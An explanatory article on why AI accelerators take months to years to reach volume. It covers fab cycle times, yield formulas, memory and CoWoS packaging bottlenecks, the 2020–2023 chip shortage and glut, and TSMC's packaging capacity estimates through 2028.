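# AI chip supply since the pandemic shortage: why new accelerators take so long to reach volume, and what that means for AI progress

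## How an AI accelerator is made and how long each step takes

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AMD and Amazon also design accelerators that are made in large numbers. AI companies use these chips, often tens of thousands working together, to train models and then run them for customers. Since 2023 these companies have wanted more accelerators than suppliers could make. In October 2026 the gap was still large, and C.C. Wei, head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

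Some buyers of accelerators are among the richest companies in the world, but even they cannot buy many more for delivery next month, mostly because the accelerators due then have been in production for about half a year. The production lines also had little spare capacity when that work began.

### From design to server

Most companies that design accelerators, such as Nvidia, own no chip factories and pay other firms to make their chips. Some also share the design work. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. The central piece of silicon then comes from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the largest foundry, with roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced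 chips.

A designer must choose a process node early. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology named for a nominal size, such as 3 nanometres. Each node has its own design rules, which are slow to learn. TSMC's Wei said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a customer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced node, then another one to two years to bring an approved product up to volume.

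Design ends with tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the foundry. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils its machines use to print the circuits, and runs a first batch of wafers. Engineers then test the chips. If they find a serious fault, the designer has to change some of the masks and wait for another batch, so one correction can take months.

Designers also cannot easily save time by taking a finished design elsewhere. Moving a chip to another plant usually adds six months. The World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022) reports that changing manufacturer typically adds a year or more, because the designer must alter the chip to suit the new manufacturer's process.

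Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across on which the foundry makes dozens of identical chips at once. For an accelerator, each chip is a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it through a mask, and then etch away, implant or deposit material where the pattern allows. A 5-nanometre chip could have 100 such layers, and a fab averages 1 to 1.5 days on each, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from ECIA, an American trade association for electronic components. (Machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light bring the total down.) The trade economist Falan Yinug gives a similar range from the industry's side in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*.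 Yinug writes that a finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes, and can go through as many as 1,400 steps.

Wafers spend much of that time waiting. They travel in lots of up to 25, and each lot queues for machines that other lots also need. According to ECIA, the waits between steps lengthen cycle time more than anything else. They also make it hard for a fab to speed up when orders rise, because the queues grow longer as its machines approach constant use. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a fact sheet from the American semiconductor lobby, explains that the industry conventionally considers a fab full when it runs above 80% of its capacity.

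Epoch AI estimates that testing the dies on a finished wafer and cutting them apart with a precision saw takes another one to four weeks.

The dies then need memory. A logic die can process data much faster than ordinary memory chips can deliver it, so designers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. The memory chips have their own long production process, and customers won't build with a new version until it has passed a set of tests called qualification.

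TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The company sets them side by side on a wafer-sized layer of very dense wiring, cuts that layer into separate packages, and mounts each package on a substrate, the board that will connect it to the server. Specialist firms, many of them in Japan and Taiwan, supply the substrates. Packaging, final assembly and the last round of tests together take about eight weeks.

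Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then combine the accelerators with ordinary processors, network equipment, cooling and power supplies to make servers and racks. Nvidia says in its fiscal 2026 annual report that its supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia. The company is adding production in the United States and Latin America, at a pace that depends on how quickly local suppliers can reach the required volume.

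Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator's logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The memory must be available by the time packaging starts. In the methodology for a related dataset, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic, counted from the completed wafer. The two logic figures are compatible if the 16 weeks are counted from roughly the middle of the wafer's time in the fab. Both are modelling assumptions with wide margins, and actual times vary by chip and by quarter.

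An accelerator takes 23 to 32 weeks to go from blank wafer to finished product: 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, one to four weeks of wafer testing and cutting, and eight weeks of packaging and final testing. Yinug's upper figure for chips in general, 26 weeks from order to delivery, falls inside that range. For delivery in mid-December, the blank wafers have to enter the fab between early May and early July, and the memory has to reach the packaging line by about 20 October. A buyer who orders in November has missed both deadlines, regardless of budget.

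### Cycle time, ramp and new capacity

The 23 to 32 weeks are a cycle time, the time one unit takes to pass through production. Ramping up a new product takes quarters, and building new capacity takes years. People who follow the chip industry often confuse cycle time with these longer durations, which leads to bad forecasts. For example, they may assume that a shortage will end in six months because the chip takes six months to make.

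Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through production. It doesn't show how many wafers a fab can start, which depends on capacity, the most a factory or line can make in a period, usually given in wafers per month. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and each takes four months, so 40,000 are in production at any moment. If its engineers cut the cycle time to three months, 10,000 wafers come out sooner than planned, once, but the fab still delivers 10,000 a month from then on.

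Lead time is how long a buyer waits from order to delivery, and it can be shorter or longer than the cycle time. Suppliers often hold stock, either finished chips or completed wafers not yet cut up, and an order filled from stored wafers needs only the weeks for packaging and testing. In a shortage the stock runs out, so new orders queue for a place on the line and suppliers turn to allocation, dividing scarce output among their customers. ECIA says that suppliers generally favour some customers over others according to contracts and strategic interest. Large buyers protect themselves with purchase commitments, contracts for future supply that they may sign years ahead. These can secure a place in the queue, but they make other buyers wait longer.

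A ramp is the rise in a new product's output from the first units to volume. It takes longer than one cycle because early output is small, early yields are poor, and engineers learn from each batch only after it is finished. Yinug allows around 24 weeks to perfect a chip's fabrication and raise yield and volume, while Wei gives one to two years for a product on an advanced node. ECIA notes that cycle times are also longest when a process is new and fall as it matures.

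TSMC's 2-nanometre node gives an idea of how production ramps up, although the figures cover many customers' products. TSMC announced that the node had entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, by the company's figures, it brought in 3% of wafer revenue. Zheng reported that the share reached 8% in the third quarter of 2026. Since total revenue was also growing, the node's revenue roughly tripled in three months. TSMC expects the node's annual output to double in 2027. Wafers were produced before they could be counted as sales, and TSMC's inventory rose by seven days in the second quarter of 2026, to 87 days, which the company attributed mainly to the 2-nanometre ramp.

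Adding new capacity takes the longest. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but Wei expected the spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

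In company announcements about new chips, "in production" has no fixed meaning. It may refer to wafers that have just entered the fab, half a year before anyone can plug in an accelerator. "First shipments" means that some finished units have left for customers, perhaps a few hundred samples for testing. Volume production is steady output at the scale customers ordered, and it is the only one of these milestones that is much use for judging supply. For a new node, foundries also distinguish volume production from "risk production", in which they make early wafers on a process they have not yet fully proven. TSMC plans risk production on its next major node, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

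If a designer announces in January that a new accelerator is in production, meaning that the first wafers have started, the times above put the first finished units between June and August. The chip reaches volume at least a quarter or two later if nothing goes wrong, and quite possibly in the following year. The designer's statements can therefore all be accurate while a data centre that ordered the chip in January is still waiting for its first unit.

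### Yield

Some dies on every wafer do not work. Yield is the share of manufactured units that work, and a change in yield can change a fab's output by half even if the fab adds no machines.

The standard simple model assumes that fatal defects, such as a particle of dust or a broken connection, land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a die, a die has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is

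Y = exp(−A × D)

which is the Poisson formula for zero events. Large dies suffer most, because area sits in the exponent, and the logic dies in leading accelerators are about as large as chipmaking machines can print in one exposure, around 8 cm². At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the formula gives a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%. At 0.05 per cm² it gives exp(−0.4), or 67%. On a wafer with room for 60 such dies, that is the difference between 27 good ones and 40.

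Halving the die area raises yield as much as halving the defect density, so a 4 cm² die at 0.1 defects per cm² also yields 67%. This is one reason to build an accelerator from several smaller dies, as AMD does. If the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them, a defect wastes only one small die, although the package is more complicated.

Usable yields are higher in practice than the formula suggests. An accelerator die consists largely of copies of the same processing block, and the designer can plan to sell it with a few of them switched off. Nvidia's H100 uses 132 of the 144 blocks on its die, so a die with a defective block can still be sold if that block is among the 12 switched off. If a die could survive any single defect, the share of saleable dies would be exp(−A × D) × (1 + A × D), which comes to 81% in the example that gave 45%. That overstates the benefit somewhat, since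 a defect may hit a circuit that has no spare. But real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects than the random model predicts. Epoch AI uses yields of 50% to 85% for logic dies on advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies.

Packaging has a yield of its own. For the mature form of CoWoS, Epoch AI assumes 95% to 99%. Those few lost per cent are expensive, because a failed package takes its good logic dies and its memory with it. To find how many wafers an order requires, Epoch AI therefore divides by both yields:

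wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

for a chip with one logic die. With 60 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, an order for 100,000 accelerators takes about 3,820 wafers at a die yield of 45% and about 2,560 at 67%. Better yields are among the few ways to get more chips out of a fab within months, and TSMC is relying on productivity gains of this general kind for 2026 and 2027, while its new fabs are under construction.

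### Output is the smallest of the inputs

An accelerator needs its logic dies, its memory and its place on a packaging line all together. Two out of three produce nothing that anyone can sell. Total output is therefore the minimum over the inputs:

output = min(logic, packaging, memory)

where each input is expressed as the number of finished accelerators it would be enough for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer has secured enough wafers for 210,000 accelerators in a quarter, enough packaging capacity for 171,000 and enough memory for 150,000. It can make 150,000 accelerators, and doubling its wafer supply would not raise that number. Memory is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits total output. Each additional accelerator's worth of memory would allow one more accelerator until output reached 171,000, a gain of 14%. Packaging would then become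 the binding constraint, and more memory would no longer raise output.

When memory is the scarce part, one more set of memory stacks lets the designer sell one more accelerator, so the designer can afford to pay well above what the stacks cost to make. An extra logic wafer is worth nothing to it that quarter. Suppliers of whichever part is scarce therefore gain bargaining power.

The effect of a better yield depends on which step improves. In the example, a better yield of logic dies would not increase output, because logic is already in surplus. A better packaging yield would increase it even though memory is the constraint, because fewer failed packages would waste less memory. If the 150,000 figure assumed a packaging yield of 95%, raising that yield to 99% would give about 156,000 accelerators from the same stock of memory.

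The input that most limits accelerator production changes over time. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory later in 2025. In January 2026 Wei called TSMC's own wafers the bottleneck, and by July he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. These accounts need not conflict, because chip designers hold different contracts and one may be short of memory while another is short of packaging.

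The model is also a little too strict, because companies can store inputs. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials at the end of January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the portion for data-centre GPUs was memory bought ahead of need. Epoch AI's data also allows for the opposite case, in which logic dies are finished but not yet packaged. Such stocks can get a designer through a bad quarter, but not through a shortage that lasts for years. Designers can also, to some extent, move scarce memory to products that use less of it per chip, so that a given supply makes more accelerators.

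Installed compute is the computing power of all the accelerators running in data centres. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, so that they can add up chips of different makes and ages. After packaging, an accelerator adds to installed compute only once it is in a working server with a network, cooling and electricity, and a shortage of any of these can become the bottleneck. Wei told investors in July 2026 that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure that the chips it delivers will not end up in storage.

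## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

From 2020 to 2023, carmakers and many other manufacturers could not get enough chips. Most of the scarce chips were cheap, older designs, such as microcontrollers, the small processors that run a single function in a car or household appliance. Few were accelerators. The shortage ended in a glut, and in late 2022 chip suppliers were cutting their spending, only months before orders for accelerators surged. One explanation for the AI chip shortage that followed is that the glut had made suppliers too cautious to add capacity.

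### Cancelled orders and full factories

Car sales stalled when the pandemic arrived in early 2020, and carmakers slashed their orders for electronic parts, according to the consultancy KPMG. Meanwhile, people who had to work and study at home bought computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) reports in *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2021) that chip sales for computers rose by 21.2% in 2020, while chip sales for cars fell by 0.3%. The annual fall was small because carmakers' demand dropped sharply and then came back within the year.

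By the time carmakers' demand for chips came back, chipmakers had filled their lines with other work. Fabs ran above 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020, well past the usual 80%, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), which drew on answers from more than 150 companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) puts the figure above 95% from December 2020. Carmakers were also in a weak position to negotiate for capacity. KPMG notes that they bought mostly through parts suppliers and had weaker ties to chipmakers than other customers did. Fires, winter storms, energy shortages and Covid closures then halted production at some fabs.

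The average lead time for chips, as tracked by the trading firm Susquehanna Financial Group, rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to fDi Intelligence (which misprints the weeks as days). Some parts took much longer, such as microcontrollers, which had reached 35.7 weeks by February 2022, according to SemiMedia's *Bloomberg: Chip lead times reached 26.2 weeks* (2022). Carmakers had waited three to four months for chips before the pandemic but came to wait a year or more, according to an analyst in S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023).

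S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021, about 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The largest quarterly loss was 3.5 million vehicles, in the third quarter of 2021. Other estimates for 2021 range from nearly 8 million, which the US Department of Commerce cited, to 10.2 million, which SMM's *AFS:2021 annual global car production reduction of 10.2 million vehicles* attributes to the forecaster AutoForecast Solutions. All these figures depend on a guess at how many vehicles the industry would otherwise have built.

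Even as carmakers ran short of chips, sales of chips designed for cars beat the previous record, set in 2018, in every month from September 2020 to November 2021, by SIA's count. Carmakers ran short partly because each new car contained more chips, and partly because a car missing a single microcontroller cannot be finished. The same constraint limits accelerator output. The median buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips had also fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021, according to the Department of Commerce, so a chip plant that closed for two or three weeks could stop a car factory on another continent.

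### Why supply responded slowly

A fab that goes from 80% to 95% of its capacity makes about a fifth more chips, but it can do that only once. Most of the industry had used up its spare capacity by the end of 2020 and then needed new capacity. SIA says a new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build, slightly less than Wei's estimate for TSMC.

SIA projected that worldwide capacity would grow by more than 20% between January 2020 and January 2022. Demand for the chips that buyers named in the Commerce survey rose by up to 17% between 2019 and 2021. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the shortage had more to do with the kind of wafers produced than the total number. The survey found the worst shortages of microcontrollers, simple analog chips and light sensors, which were made largely on decades-old nodes between 40 and 250 nanometres.

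S&P Global Mobility reports that these old nodes receive much less investment than advanced ones, probably because of price. A fab that has made 180-nanometre chips for twenty years has already paid for its machines, so it can sell cheaply and still make money. A new fab would have to match those prices while still paying for its machines. Even a chipmaker that wanted to expand might have struggled, because equipment for older chips was already hard to find before 2020. Chipmakers also risked finishing a new fab too late. A fab begun in January 2021 would have opened between July 2022 and January 2023, when lead times had already started to fall.

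*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, calls such shortages the clearest proof that chip capacity takes years to grow. It considers the car-chip shortage a relatively easy case, since cars use only about 10% of the world's chips and do not need the most advanced ones. The construction times also apply to AI chips, but the length of the car-chip shortage is a poorer guide to AI supply, because suppliers had little reason to add capacity for cheap, older chips and have a much stronger one now that companies will pay very high prices for accelerators.

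### Double ordering

In a shortage, buyers order more than they need. Suppose ten manufacturers each need 100 chips a month and their supplier can make 800, so the real shortfall is 200. If the supplier fills the same share of every order, each manufacturer gets 80. A manufacturer that expects this may order 200 in the hope of getting more. If all ten do so, the supplier has orders for 2,000 chips but still makes 800, and each manufacturer still gets 80. The larger orders have gained them nothing, but a manufacturer that goes back to ordering 100 while the other nine order 200 would get only 42.

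The supplier now has orders for two and a half times its output, although real demand is only a quarter above its output. If it expands to match those orders, it will build far too much capacity. As soon as deliveries improve, buyers all cancel their duplicate orders at once and draw on any extra stock they have received, so orders fall below what buyers actually use.

Longer lead times also inflate orders, even if every buyer is honest. A manufacturer that uses chips at a steady rate and waits 13.6 weeks for delivery must keep 13.6 weeks' worth on order. When the wait grows to 27.1 weeks, it must order an extra 13.5 weeks' worth, although it uses no more chips than before. Spread over the two years in which lead times doubled, these extra orders alone would have raised total orders about 13% above use. When lead times shorten again, buyers can cut their orders by the same amount. Supply-chain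 researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect, and *Improving Supply Chain Coordination by Linking Dynamic Procurement Decision to Multi-Agent System* (2010) lists rationing, inflated orders and variable lead times among its causes.

Between January 2021 and January 2022, Nvidia's outstanding commitments to suppliers more than tripled, from $2.54 billion to $9.00 billion, while its annual revenue grew by 61%. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* attributes the increase in commitments to longer lead times.

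How much of the demand in 2021 came from duplicate orders is unclear. Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the US survey found no evidence of hoarding, and buyers with less than five days' stock were not hoarding the chips they lacked most. But low stocks don't rule out duplicate orders, because an order adds nothing to a buyer's stock until the supplier fills it, and in 2021 suppliers were far behind. The excess appeared in 2022, mostly in other kinds of chip.

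### The glut of 2022

In 2022, inflation, rising interest rates and lockdowns in China reduced sales of consumer electronics, Blanchard and Wu (2022) reported for Reuters. Chip lead times peaked in May and fell to about 24 weeks by December, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023). Susquehanna's analyst attributed the decline more to weaker demand than to new supply. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that TSMC's 7-nanometre lines were running below capacity by October and that the company expected its customers to be working off excess stock until mid-2023.

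Carmakers were still short of chips at this point. A fab set up for phone processors cannot simply switch to microcontrollers, and chips for cars must pass stricter tests. Some chipmakers moved capacity from phones and PCs to cars. Carmakers also planned around steadier deliveries and put the chips they had into their more profitable models. By mid-2023 these adjustments had ended most of the disruption, although S&P Global Mobility warned that old nodes still lacked capacity.

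Nvidia had bought too much, and in the year to January 2023 it took $2.17 billion of inventory charges, mainly for gaming and data-centre chips of its Ampere generation, the one before the H100. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes $1.13 billion of that to supplies the company had committed to buy but no longer expected to need. Double ordering was not the whole cause, since Nvidia also mentions disappointing demand, particularly in China. Nvidia wrote off part of its supply of AI accelerators shortly before it became unable to make enough of them.

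Memory makers suffered most, because memory is a fairly standard product and its price drops quickly when there is too much of it. Micron's revenue halved in the year to August 2023, from $30.76 billion to $15.54 billion, and the company lost $5.83 billion, according to its *Form 8-K* (2023). The loss included $1.83 billion of write-downs on unsold stock. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, or nearly $6 billion. Samsung's chip division lost 4.58 trillion won in the first quarter alone, its first operating loss since 2009, as DW's *Samsung records lowest quarterly profit in 14 years* (2023) reported.

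Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung all cut production, and the first two also cut investment sharply. Micron reduced its net capital spending from $11.98 billion to $7.01 billion and started close to 30% fewer wafers. In October 2022 SK Hynix (2022) described an "unprecedented deterioration" in the memory market and announced that it would more than halve its investment the next year. Samsung waited longest to cut output, partly to take market share from its rivals, and its inventory had grown to 52.2 trillion won by the end of 2022, according to Deccan Herald's *Samsung to cut memory chip output after worst profit since 2009*. It cut output in April 2023.

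### Did the glut make suppliers too cautious for AI?

Seven months after SK Hynix announced its cuts, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand" for the H100 and related products. Given how long fabs take to build, a fab that a memory maker decided against in early 2023 would have been adding to supply in 2025, when memory became the tightest input for accelerators.

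Some of the cuts were also slow to reverse. Micron moved idle machines to its newer memory processes, which permanently reduced the number of wafers it could handle, and it expected to start far fewer wafers than in 2022 "for the foreseeable future", according to StorageNewsletter. (Newer processes store more data on each wafer, so its memory output fell by less.) Daum's *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment* reported that in January 2024, with SK Hynix back in profit, its finance chief still wanted to use existing plants for as long as possible. This is better evidence of caution than the cuts of 2022 and 2023, when memory makers were short of cash. Micron's operating cash flow fell from $15.18 billion in fiscal 2022 to $1.56 billion the next year, so it might have had to cut back even if its managers had wanted to expand.

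TSMC's behaviour fits the claim less well. It lowered its spending plan for 2022 from about $40 billion to $36 billion, but that was still a record (Shen, 2022, *TSMC cuts capex outlook after record 3Q22 profit*). TSMC attributed only half of the cut to the weaker outlook and the other half to late equipment deliveries. The idle lines were also 7-nanometre ones, while the H100 uses a newer node. The first shortage of the AI boom was in packaging, and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed it on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Even a company that had invested normally through 2022 would probably have been unprepared for that rise.

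Any caution at Nvidia was brief. Its supply commitments had fallen to $4.92 billion by January 2023 but were back up to $7.27 billion a quarter later, according to its *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary*. Samsung kept investing heavily while it cut output, according to KED Global's *Samsung prepares for DRAM upturn with bold investment*. Even SK Hynix was cautious only about some products. It planned to double its HBM capacity in 2024 while still cutting back on older types of memory, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand* (2024).

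The claim is fairly convincing for memory in general but weak for logic and packaging. Even for memory, it explains only part of the later shortage, because suppliers expected AI demand to grow but didn't know how large it would be. SK Hynix predicted growing demand from AI data centres in the same announcement as its investment cut.

The AI shortage also differs from the earlier one in ways that make it harder to end. In 2021 many industries competed for a wide range of mostly old chips. Since 2023 a few very rich AI companies have competed for a few advanced inputs, which only one to three suppliers can make in quantity. These AI companies often pay well in advance, so suppliers risk less by expanding for them than they would have by expanding for carmakers. But the earlier shortage eased largely because consumers bought fewer phones and PCs, and AI companies have not yet cut back in the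 same way.

Accelerators would very likely have run short in 2023 even without the pandemic, because TSMC had not built enough packaging lines for demand to triple. The pandemic did help cause the shortage of 2020, by shifting demand faster than fabs could follow, and the glut that followed probably left the world with less memory capacity by 2025 than it would otherwise have had.

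## Nvidia's H100 and the shortage of packaging

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. In September it said the chip was in full production, and the first servers from its partners were due in October. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and within a few months many kinds of companies wanted accelerators to train and run similar models. The H100 reached volume in mid-2023, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue jumped from $4.28 billion in the quarter to April to $10.32 billion in the quarter to July, mostly because of the H100 and related products. Taking about 15 months to go from announcement to volume is ordinary for a chip on an advanced node, but it was unusual for buyers to want far more chips than the supply chain could finish.

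### The wait for an H100

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that by July 2023 the H100 had sold out until the first quarter of 2024. They expected Nvidia to reach more than 400,000 H100s a quarter and still not meet demand. They wrote that OpenAI could not release models that handle images, or versions that read longer texts, because it lacked the GPUs to run them. They also thought some buyers were ordering out of fear. Start-ups with no proven business were buying, and Chinese companies were stocking up before the United States tightened its export controls.

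Analysts at UBS put the wait for an H100 at eight to eleven months in late 2023 and at three to four months by February 2024. In April 2024 the head of Dell's business in Taiwan put it at two to three months. Packaging and final testing alone take about eight weeks, so the queue was probably short by then. For the H100 itself, the worst of the shortage lasted about a year.

Buyers complained that they could not get GPUs, while Nvidia and TSMC talked specifically about packaging. In August 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had qualified additional suppliers for key steps such as CoWoS packaging. In September TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said TSMC could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand for CoWoS and expected to catch up in a year and a half.

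Logic wafers for the H100 were easy to get. Its logic die is made on a customised version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Patel and colleagues estimated that the glut of 2022 had left those lines running below 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered far more wafers than it could yet package, and TSMC stored them almost finished in what the industry calls a die bank. Memory was tight as well as packaging, but this stockpile shows that the supply of logic dies did not limit H100 production. Because the dies were already in stock, a new packaging line could add to Nvidia's sales within about two months.

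### How CoWoS works

An H100 package has an 814-square-millimetre logic die in the middle, with six places for memory stacks around it. In the most common version, five of these places hold 16-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that keeps the package rigid.

Each memory stack exchanges data with the logic die over 1,024 lines at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. Five stacks need 5,120 data lines, plus others for power and control. The lines must also be only millimetres long, because longer ones take more energy to drive. The wiring on a circuit board or an ordinary package substrate is too coarse to fit that many lines into that space.

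The dense wiring layer in CoWoS gets around this. In an H100 it is a thin sheet of silicon called an interposer, and TSMC prints its wires with the methods it uses for chips, so they can be very fine. The main steps are as follows:

1. TSMC prints the wiring on a silicon wafer and makes vertical connections down into the silicon.
2. Machines place the logic dies and memory stacks on the wafer and join them to the wiring through tiny solder bumps.
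3. TSMC encases the dies in a moulding compound and grinds the back of the wafer until the vertical connections are exposed. The interposer is then about 0.1 millimetres thick.
4. TSMC cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on its substrate.

Larger interposers are harder to make. A chipmaking machine can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. The H100's logic die nearly fills this area, called the reticle limit. An interposer that also carries the memory has to be much larger, so TSMC prints it in several exposures that must line up exactly. The largest in 2023, for AMD's MI300 accelerator, was 3.5 times the reticle limit. Interposers that large and thin can crack or peel apart during production.

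A designer could avoid advanced packaging by using ordinary memory outside the package, as gaming GPUs do, but the accelerator would be much slower. Switching to another kind of advanced packaging was not easy either. AMD first designed the MI300 for a cheaper form of CoWoS, with a wiring layer made of organic material instead of silicon. Patel and colleagues believe that warping and heat forced AMD back to silicon. If so, even a switch between two of TSMC's own methods could go wrong.

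### Why TSMC had so few packaging lines

Before the AI boom, few products needed CoWoS. Xilinx, the first customer, used it to join several programmable chips into one, and later customers used it for networking chips and supercomputer processors. High-bandwidth memory could have created a mass market for such packaging when AMD began putting it in gaming cards in 2015. But the memory cost more and made little difference to games, so AMD went back to a cheaper kind.

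By 2023 most CoWoS demand already came from AI, so a slump in phones or PCs could not free up much packaging capacity, as it had for 5-nanometre wafers. AI customers had used up the remaining spare capacity by the end of the first quarter.

TSMC had space to expand packaging. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, which Patel and colleagues thought could eventually handle about a million wafers a year, or some 83,000 a month, across several packaging methods. That was more than five times TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. But most of the plant was still empty cleanroom that TSMC had to fill with machines.

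Judging by the production steps, TSMC needed tools that deposit and plate metal for the wiring, grinders that thin the wafers, moulding equipment, and machines that place dies very precisely. It could borrow some of these from lines that packaged smartphone processors by a different method, because several of the steps overlap, but it had to order the rest from equipment makers. Finished packages also need testing, and in July 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei said that testers had run short too, because some customers' products now needed more of them.

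Better yields could not have eased the shortage much, at least in recent years. CoWoS yields are now above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Even a perfect process would add only about 2% to output.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. When analysts asked for the 2026 figure in October 2025, its managers declined to give one, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. So every figure in the table is an outside estimate, usually from analysts or from equipment makers who know what TSMC has ordered. Growth rates are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

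| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| End of 2026, expected | 130,000 | 86% |
| 2027, reported target | 200,000 | 54% |
| 2028, reported plan | 260,000 | 30% |

The ranges are so wide that growth could have been anywhere from 119% to 208% in 2024 and from 63% to 114% in 2025. Still, if the 2026 figure is right, capacity grew about ninefold in three years, roughly doubling every year, which is faster than anyone can expand a wafer fab.

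The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from equipment makers, cited in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, then raised the number. In that report, the 2027 target is a minimum, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese reporting, gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028, so the forecasts for reaching that capacity differ by about a year.

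Growth in wafers per month also overstates growth in the number of accelerators, because packages keep getting larger. A 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, has room for at most 23 packages at 3.5 times the reticle limit and at most 16 at 5 times. The real numbers are lower, since rectangles waste space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC now makes packages of 5 times the limit in volume and is developing versions of 9 and 14 times, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October 2026 call. At 14 times the limit, a wafer would yield at most five packages, though each would contain far more computing power than an H100. Doubling CoWoS capacity therefore no longer doubles the number of accelerators.

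The pace of expansion now depends heavily on equipment makers. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, that they need at least seven to nine months to deliver. At that pace, machines TSMC orders in December 2026 will arrive between July and September 2027, and TSMC must then install and adjust them. In July some equipment makers worried that deliveries would be late because TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its 2027 orders among them. TSMC said that month that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

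Money seems to be less of an obstacle. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with 10% to 20% of that, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei said the company moves money between wafer production and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is.

### Has the shortage ended?

Mark Liu's September 2023 forecast implied that CoWoS supply would catch up around March 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) suggests that he was roughly right. It estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of the world's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added lines during 2025, their share fell to roughly 80–85%, and the bottleneck moved to memory.

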